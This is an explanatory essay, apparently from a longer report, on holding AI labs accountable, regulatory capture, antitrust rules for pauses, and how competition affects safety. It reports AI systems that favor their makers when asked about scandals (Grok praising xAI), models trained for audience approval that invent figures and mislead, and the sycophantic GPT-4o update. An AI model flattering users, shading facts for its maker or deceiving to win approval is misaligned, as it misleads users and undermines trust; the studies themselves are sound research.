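Coase was just as skeptical of the people who supply ideas. He pointed out that British newspapers supported limits on BBC news broadcasts that would have competed with them. Writers and speakers also depend on controversy, so they don't necessarily gain when people come to accept the truth.

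He concluded only that people should hold a consistent view of how competent governments are, not that governments should control debate. But he deliberately avoided discussing democracy, which is where the two markets differ most. A government can silence its critics by regulating speech, but not by regulating bread. This objection is serious when a rule stops people from expressing opinions, but much weaker when a rule makes companies reveal facts.

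### A test for public forums

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) proposes that a company or an AI system is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, a group of customers or an electorate, when the forum can demand information, discuss it with those responsible and impose a consequence. Kun finds all three powers in the Magna Carta of 1215, which created a body of 25 barons. Any four of them could take a complaint to the king, and all 25 could use force if he ignored it.

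Markets sometimes supply the consequence. Makers of networking equipment submit their products to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that didn't work with their laptop. But buyers have a much harder time recognizing an unsafe AI model. The table applies Kun's test to five other ways of holding AI companies to account.

| Forum | Can it demand information? | Can it question the company? | Can it impose a consequence? |
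|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Yes, on the subjects that the law lists | Only if the agency has the power and the staff | Yes, usually a fine |
| Whistleblower protection | No, but insiders can volunteer it | No | Only through a regulator, a court or bad publicity |
| Structured debate | Only if its rules require disclosure | Yes, if the company takes part | Only if the judge has authority |
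| Forecasting markets | No | No | Only if buyers or officials act on the price |
| Citizen deliberation | Usually not | Yes, if the company attends | Only if a government or company agrees to act |

Mandatory reporting comes closest to working on its own. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a lab expects the state to discover one hidden incident in four, the expected fine for hiding one is at most $250,000. The lab could easily lose more than that by reporting the incident if the report cost it a large contract.

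Evidence that disclosure laws make people safer is also weaker than it once seemed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data in 2019 and found no convincing evidence that the grades reduced illness. They found that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began had distorted the earlier comparison.

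### Employees who speak out

Employees can report problems that an agency doesn't know to ask about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases they studied at large American companies, while the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may therefore matter as well as protection. A warning about a dangerous model recovers no stolen money, so a reward would have to come from another source, such as fines.

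SB 53 forbids labs from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on other laws. Companies can also discourage former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, departing staff could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

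Employees can also put pressure on labs without revealing any secrets. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Acting together protected the signers, because no lab can easily replace hundreds of skilled people. But outsiders learn only what insiders think from such a letter, and still need evidence.

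Resigning is a stronger signal because the employee gives up more. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders have no good way to settle that dispute without seeing the company's records.

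On October 8, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Departures hurt labs, which compete for scarce researchers, but they also remove potential witnesses. Suppose 20 employees would report a serious violation if they saw it, and each has a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If 15 of them leave, that chance falls to 41%. Leaving makes the most sense for people who have little influence inside and no safe way to report what they see. Better legal protection for reporting would give them a stronger reason to stay.

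### Debates, forecasts and citizens' panels

Kun observes that people who work on AI accountability usually focus on getting information and often neglect discussion. Structured debate could fill this gap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. The models could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The experiment was close to Milgrom and Roberts' favorable case because the debaters had opposed goals and equal access to the facts, but a lab's critics rarely have such access.

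Argument has done less to settle disagreements about the long-term risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, spent months exchanging arguments. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups also underestimated progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On average, the experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

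A forecasting market adds money to the argument. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents suggests a 75% chance. If a lab's reassurances made a contract on an accident too cheap, anyone who knew better could profit by buying it. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, doubt that such prices deserve the trust people place in them. They studied Polymarket, a leading platform, for four months and held sessions with 27 people. They argue that the platform removes important context in four stages:

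1. Staff choose the questions. According to one participant, they reject vague or distasteful ones.
2. The price hides people's motives. Someone who bets against her own candidate to soften a defeat looks like someone who expects the defeat.
3. The main page hides who moved the price. A few rich traders can look like a broad consensus to anyone who can't read the transaction records.
4. Disputes about the outcome disappear from the main page once the bet is settled. A participant said that it takes a $750 deposit to propose or challenge an outcome, and that wealthy people can buy votes in a dispute.

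The study is evidence of how people misread prices, but it didn't measure how often the prices are wrong. If a hedge or a large bet pushes a price too far, other traders can profit by pushing it back. But this correction is weak when only a lab's staff know the truth, and it fails completely for the worst outcome, human extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet.

Citizens' panels can include people who would be harmed but have no money in the market. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The model Anthropic trained on the results showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The public can evidently write workable rules, but this group had no power to make Anthropic adopt them. Governments can give a panel more influence.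 Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution.

### Companies that shape the discussion about themselves

All these forums depend on information that the labs largely control, and the labs also influence which questions people ask. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The researchers think this vocabulary narrows the debate. Word counts are weak evidence of that, because a company can discuss fairness or lost jobs without using the word "ethics".

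A newer difficulty is that people ask AI systems about the companies that make them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether the answers favor the maker. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and links on the technology forum Hacker News. They asked 21 models, three from each company, about the stories using 25 kinds of prompt, such as whether a story was accurate or whether the user should boycott the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

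A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some companies have worse scandals. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the equation

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

where $Y$ is how favorable an answer is and $\mu$ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $\chi$ is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so $\theta_c$ measures the extra favor that company $c$'s models show it. A value of 1 would mean the best possible treatment for the maker and the worst possible for everyone else.

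| Company | Partiality ($\theta_c$) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate effect on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.0 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | 0.0 |

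The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effects are modest, and a user couldn't detect most of them in a single conversation, but they could influence opinion across millions of conversations. In one extreme case, Grok 4.3 was given a report that an earlier Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's openness.

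The study doesn't establish whether companies intended this. Anthropic's published guidelines tell its Claude models to be careful about actions that could harm the company's reputation, which might affect how they discuss the company. A company might also train its models on flattering text written by its own staff. Finke and Casper mention a third possibility, that a model comes to protect its maker without anyone training it to.

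The newest models from the four partial companies tended to be the least partial. This may be real progress, but the models may also have recognized the test. Newer models have since replaced them. Two Claude models, and no others, sometimes warned users about their own conflict of interest. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train their models to do this.

They also advise journalists and researchers to consult models from more than one company, or none. That is sensible for a scandal at a single lab, because its rivals' models are less likely to play it down. It offers less protection against a bias that all the companies' models share. The study measures only whether models treat their own makers differently from other companies, so if every model were equally lenient toward the whole AI industry, every company's score would be zero.

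## The case against letting leading firms shape the rules

AI companies can influence laws as well as public opinion. In the fall of 2026, the heads of several leading labs asked for rules on frontier AI, and critics on the left and the right replied that such rules would mostly protect the labs. Some of these critics want stricter rules than the labs have proposed, and want someone else to write them.

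### Stigler's theory of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Only a government can levy taxes or forbid new companies to enter a market, so these powers are valuable to the companies already there. Politicians need votes and money, which an organized industry can supply.

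The public tends to lose this contest because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule that keeps out newcomers earns three companies an extra $600 million a year and costs 100 million households $7 each. Society loses $100 million. But each company gains $200 million and can afford plenty of lobbyists, while no household will spend a day fighting over $7.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, gives the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example of capture. The board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance airline. But capture can last for decades without being permanent. Congress took away the board's control over routes and fares in 1978, even though most of the large airlines objected.

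Scholars still disagree about how much of regulation Stigler's theory explains. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Sam Peltzman stresses the theory's lasting influence, while Cass Sunstein is skeptical. Richard Epstein accepts that interest groups still drive politics but thinks other groups often have more influence than industry.

Technology companies can also gain influence over the law because governments rely on them for digital infrastructure and for information about it. Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon call this "technological capture", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026). METR's redacted report on Anthropic is a small example, since Anthropic decided which evidence about its own speed the public could read.

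Regulatory capture can lead to too little regulation as well as too much. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules and rules that favor some goals over others. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture from 100 news articles. Their list shows how companies try to influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* adds that an industry can complain of capture to block a rule it dislikes.

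### Rules that only large firms can afford

A rule that costs every company about the same amount can shut out small rivals. Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer $30 million a year for audits, lawyers and security staff. That is 0.15% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 60% for a start-up that earns $50 million. The lab might even want the law, because if the law drives out a start-up that would have taken $100 million a year of the lab's profits, the lab ends up $70 million a year better off.

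Legislators can prevent much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thresholds based on computing power protect newcomers less, because a start-up that wants to compete with the leading labs has to train a very large model before it has much revenue.

But $30 million adds little to the hundreds of millions that such a start-up must already spend on training. The fixed-cost argument is therefore most convincing against broad rules that also cover small developers and businesses that adapt AI models. It is weaker against rules that cover only a handful of frontier labs, unless those rules let established companies delay a newcomer's approval or write their own methods into the standard.

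### When safety expectations help newcomers

Pressure to be safe can also help newcomers if most of it falls on the market leader. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each train an AI to balance usefulness against safety. The established company has more data but faces more scrutiny, so it has to meet a stricter safety limit to avoid damage to its reputation.

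Each company labels a share $\alpha$ of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest answers. With unlimited data, the results are

$$\text{performance error} = (1-\alpha)^2 G \qquad\qquad \text{safety violation} = \alpha^2 G$$

where $G$ measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are. If $G = 1$ and the established company's safety violation can't exceed 0.49, it can use at most 70% useful answers. Its performance error is then at least 0.09, however much data it has. The table compares it with three possible newcomers.

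| Company | Largest safety violation allowed | Share of useful answers | Lowest possible performance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Newcomer with no limit | None | 100% | 0 |
| Newcomer with a looser limit | 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Newcomer with almost the same limit | 0.50 | 71% | 0.086 |

A newcomer's limited data adds to its error. The newcomer with no safety limit can have an extra error of 0.09 and still match the established company, so it needs relatively little data. The newcomer with almost the same limit as the established company can have an extra error of only about 0.004, so it needs far more data. If the limits were exactly the same, no finite amount of data would let a newcomer match a company with unlimited data.

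Jagadeesan and colleagues also calculate how quickly a newcomer's need for data grows, using values based on research into language models. When the newcomer faces no safety limit and the established company has a moderately large dataset, making that dataset 16 times larger means the newcomer needs only 8 times as much data. Once the established company's dataset passes a certain size, the newcomer's requirement stops growing. But if both companies face limits and the established one has unlimited data, halving the difference between the limits multiplies the newcomer's requirement by about 8. Once the limits are close together, halving the difference multiplies it by about 15 or more.

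A regulator that wants both safety and competition therefore faces a tradeoff. Looser rules help newcomers enter the market, but in this model the newcomers win customers partly by being less safe. Equal rules remove that advantage. The tradeoff is smaller when safe answers are also useful, because a company then gains less from a looser limit. The model shows that safety pressure doesn't necessarily protect the leader, but it can't show whether a real safety law would help or hurt start-ups overall, because it uses a simple statistical method and leaves out the cost of audits.

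### The dispute of fall 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made an early charge of capture when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that it was hurting start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's plan for legislation regulatory capture. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild, because large companies don't need to capture rules that they created themselves.

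Critics on the left want regulation but don't trust the labs to design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying no rules are necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organize safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

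In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank regulator, because banks obey their regulators under threat of serious government penalties.

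The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to the charge in a blog post, *What regulatory capture actually looks like*, arguing that the standard model of capture doesn't apply. His fellow blogger Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, but offers a different explanation. Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, Cowen says that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. In his account, they already have plenty of money, and each wants to win because he thinks his own company would serve the world best, so he sees no conflict between self-interest and altruism.

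On this view, the three do worry about safety, but they worry more about losing. Cowen's evidence is that labs kept increasing their investment in computing power while they talked about a pause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a lab that sincerely wants a common limit has a reason to buy chips until the limit exists. Slowing down alone would only help its rivals.

Cowen would like the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly tied in a competitive market. That would keep any one company from gaining too much power, a danger that most race models leave out. But it might also make an accident more likely, because in Gan's calculations the risk of catastrophe rises with each additional lab. Whether a near tie is good therefore depends on whether one fears a single winner more than what rivals would do to keep up.

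In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that warnings about AI are sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Several researchers gave up valuable shares to leave labs and speak out. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology.

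This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. Sincere people can favor rules that benefit them. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point with Sunday bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. At an AI lab, the same person could support a rule on moral grounds and profit from it.

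A lab can profit from a rule that is also good for the public. In the earlier example of two labs that might release models early, a rule that made both wait was good for the labs and for everyone else. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A rule's details are therefore a better guide to whether it serves the public than its supporters' motives are. It is hard to see a speed limit that applies equally to the three largest labs as an attack on start-ups, but a licensing system that automatically approves existing labs would deserve suspicion.

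### What labs can already agree on

Hanley and Rao's objection raises the question of how much the labs need an exemption. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification.

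*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several existing legal tools that help companies collaborate on safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. A 2015 law exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, but Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones.

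| Arrangement | Effect on price or output | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Labs share safety research or test each other's models | None directly | Rule of reason |
| Labs share information about cyber threats | None directly | Exempt if it fits the 2015 law |
| Each lab decides on its own to pause | Less output, but no agreement | Little risk |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Less output | Uncertain |
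| Labs agree directly to pause | Less output | Possibly illegal per se |
| Labs agree on prices | Higher prices | Illegal per se |
| A law orders every lab to pause | Less output, but no agreement | Little risk |

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why a direct agreement to pause is the hardest case. To make a pause work, labs would need firm promises, inspections and penalties, all of which would help prove an illegal agreement. Safety might not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risk, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of lawsuits, including some from state attorneys general.

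The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) welcomed the inquiry. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) explains that Article 101 of the EU treaty similarly forbids anticompetitive agreements but allows exemptions, for example when an agreement promotes technical progress and consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

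Congress could go further by passing an antitrust exemption for AI. In September 2026, Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add one to a defense bill. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have backed a bill on such an exemption. A bill would make the most difference if it covered pauses. One covering only joint research would mostly give labs more confidence about things they can probably do already.

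Any exemption for pauses would need careful limits, because a pause can also raise prices. A lab that knows no rival will release a better model for six months has less reason to cut the price of its current model. To enforce a pause, labs need to exchange test results and proof that training has stopped, but they don't need to discuss prices, customers or sales plans. Felstead would allow limits on output only in response to specific dangers, for a fixed time and under review. ProMarket gives a similar warning about companies that cooperate to defend against AI cyberattacks, and suggests Justice Department reviews to keep them from forming a cartel.

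These conditions answer part of Hanley and Rao's objection, but a legal requirement to pause would answer more of it, because labs would then need no agreement. American antitrust law already lets companies lobby together for such a requirement, but it also lets them do so for laws that would hurt their competitors, which is how regulatory capture often begins.

### Political spending

The AI industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over state laws, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65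 million on state elections.

Anthropic announced the same month that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donation could be an attempt to buy favorable rules, in line with Sacks's view, or a company acting on its beliefs, in line with Alexander's. These figures date from early in an election year, so the final totals are probably higher, and some political groups don't have to name their donors. So far, though, the largest known sums have come from people and companies that want fewer rules. That fits the worries of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study better than the theory that labs are buying strict regulation.

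### Separation and public computing

Many critics of the labs would rather reduce the companies' power than rely on officials to resist it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that AI problems often start in older markets, such as cloud computing, search and app stores, which Congress never properly regulated. It calls for a new expert agency, which would depend less on the companies for information if it could hire enough specialists.

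Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, doubt that open-source AI can provide enough competition, and they prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits after the damage is done. One such rule is structural separation, which stops a company from owning several stages of a supply chain. According to AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, this could mean keeping cloud companies out of the market for general AI models, or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

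Google sells computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company, but it also competes with Anthropic through its own models. If chips ran short, Google could favor its own researchers or charge rivals more. Separating cloud companies from AI developers is meant to prevent this, since a separate cloud company would have no model of its own to favor.

Separating cloud companies from AI labs also has drawbacks. Labs get much of their money from cloud companies, and a cloud company that develops its own models can design chips and software to work well together. Barnett (2026), writing in the *Journal of Corporation Law*, calls the case against AI companies "precrime antitrust" because it would punish abuses that haven't happened. If separation allowed more labs to reach the frontier, it could also intensify the race between them, so separation would be safer if combined with a common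 limit on the speed of development.

Public computing would give universities and small developers another place to train models while leaving private clouds alone. The United States began testing a National AI Research Resource in 2024. The pilot relies partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, so it does little to make researchers independent of them. A publicly owned system would do more, but one large enough to train a leading model would be very expensive.

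### A public developer

A government could also build AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome, even though it adds another competitor. The project might reach AGI first and do so more safely, and its presence can encourage private labs to be more careful.

An invented example shows why the second effect matters. Suppose private labs are certain to reach AGI first and have a 20% chance of causing a disaster when they do. A public lab then joins the race, with a one-in-three chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If the private labs don't change their behavior, the overall risk falls to 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 5% = 15%. But if they hurry in response and their own risk rises above 27.5%, the overall risk will be higher than the original 20%.

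The public lab also has to stay cautious. Officials who feared a foreign rival, or wanted a success before an election, might push it to go faster, and private labs would then have one more competitor to race against. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This fits the model, but it would give a few approved companies the protection from rivals that Stigler warned about.

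Swiss public universities released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, trained on a public supercomputer. Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model and let others inspect it. But it was well behind the best private models, so its release couldn't show whether a public lab at the frontier would make private labs more careful.

A deeper objection, from people who distrust governments, is that a state that owned the most powerful AI could use it for surveillance, censorship or war, and citizens can't switch governments as easily as they can switch chatbots. A government that both regulated AI companies and competed with them could also write rules to favor its own lab. Elections and courts provide some protection, as would an independent regulator. But secrecy would weaken all three, and governments would be tempted to keep an advanced military AI secret. Public computing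 carries less of this risk because the government would supply the machines without controlling the models that others train on them.

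## Does competitive pressure make people, firms and AI systems less careful?

Supporters of a common limit on the pace of AI development think competition makes labs careless, while supporters of rivalry think it keeps them honest. Their theoretical models can't settle the matter, because they rest on assumptions about how companies respond to incentives. Evidence has to come from observing people, AI systems and firms under pressure. Experiments with people can isolate one kind of pressure, but volunteers playing for a few pounds are in a very different position from people running a lab. Training experiments show how competition for approval changes an AI model, but so far most have used small models and simulated customers. Companies' conduct is the most relevant evidence, but outsiders see very little of it.

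### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers who played rival technology companies. The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round.
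2. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
3. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
4. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

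Under these rules, a player can score very well by being a little reckless. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback and averages about 99 points, while choosing it every round averages only 12.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. People who picked riskier gambles in a separate task weren't more likely to choose Unsafe either.

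After seeing how people played, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people do respond to a large enough change in risk, but the comparison is weak. The groups played at different times, and 69% of the people in the new group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

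In analyses the researchers hadn't planned, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for this, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not prove cause and effect,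 because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

A reckless winner in the experiment could lose only their own earnings, so the study doesn't test whether competition makes people indifferent to harming others, which is the main worry about AI. It also can't measure the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. Earlier experiments come closer to measuring it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risk when a contest rewarded mainly the winner or when they were unlikely to win, although the effect varied with the design and the participants.

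### AI models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou studied what happens to AI models when developers train them to be popular. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value. El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, writing campaign speeches for congressional candidates and writing social media posts about the news.

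For each task, the model wrote two versions of a message based on a factual source, such as a product description, with instructions to stay true to it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character commented on the two versions and chose one.

El and Zou used these choices to train models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to produce the version that most characters preferred and threw the other away. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

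The paper's summary pairs each gain with a cost:

- a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing
- a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior

These gains are percentage points above 50%, so the "6.3% gain in sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. The paired figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The table instead takes each gain and its accompanying harms from the same run, using text feedback.

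| Task and model | Contests won | Problem | Messages with the problem before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% | +8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
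| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | +16% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% | +40% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That would still matter on a large platform, where it would add about 31,000 faulty posts per million. But "disinformation" here means any figure that the source doesn't contain. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. Social media posts by the other model, Llama, contained fewer invented numbers after training than before.

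The 14% rise in deceptive marketing may not be real. GPT-4o checked the same sales pitches three times. In two of those checks, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language again rose on average. Invented numbers in campaign speeches did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, three of the four trained models invented fewer numbers than before.

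Training a model on simulated customers can also make it more persuasive to real people. When 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products, they chose the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the test doesn't show how they would react if they discovered a false claim.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the "rival" during training was another draft by the same model and El and Zou never varied the number of competitors. A monopolist that trained its model to please the same audience might get the same result. El and Zou also didn't train a model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's taste and how much from the extra training.

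The simulated customers couldn't return a product or look up a fact, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. Their results therefore support only the conclusion that competing for people who can't check what they are told sometimes makes a model less honest. The convex hull condition does little to protect such people.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a real product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

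In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had limited *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Users in trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

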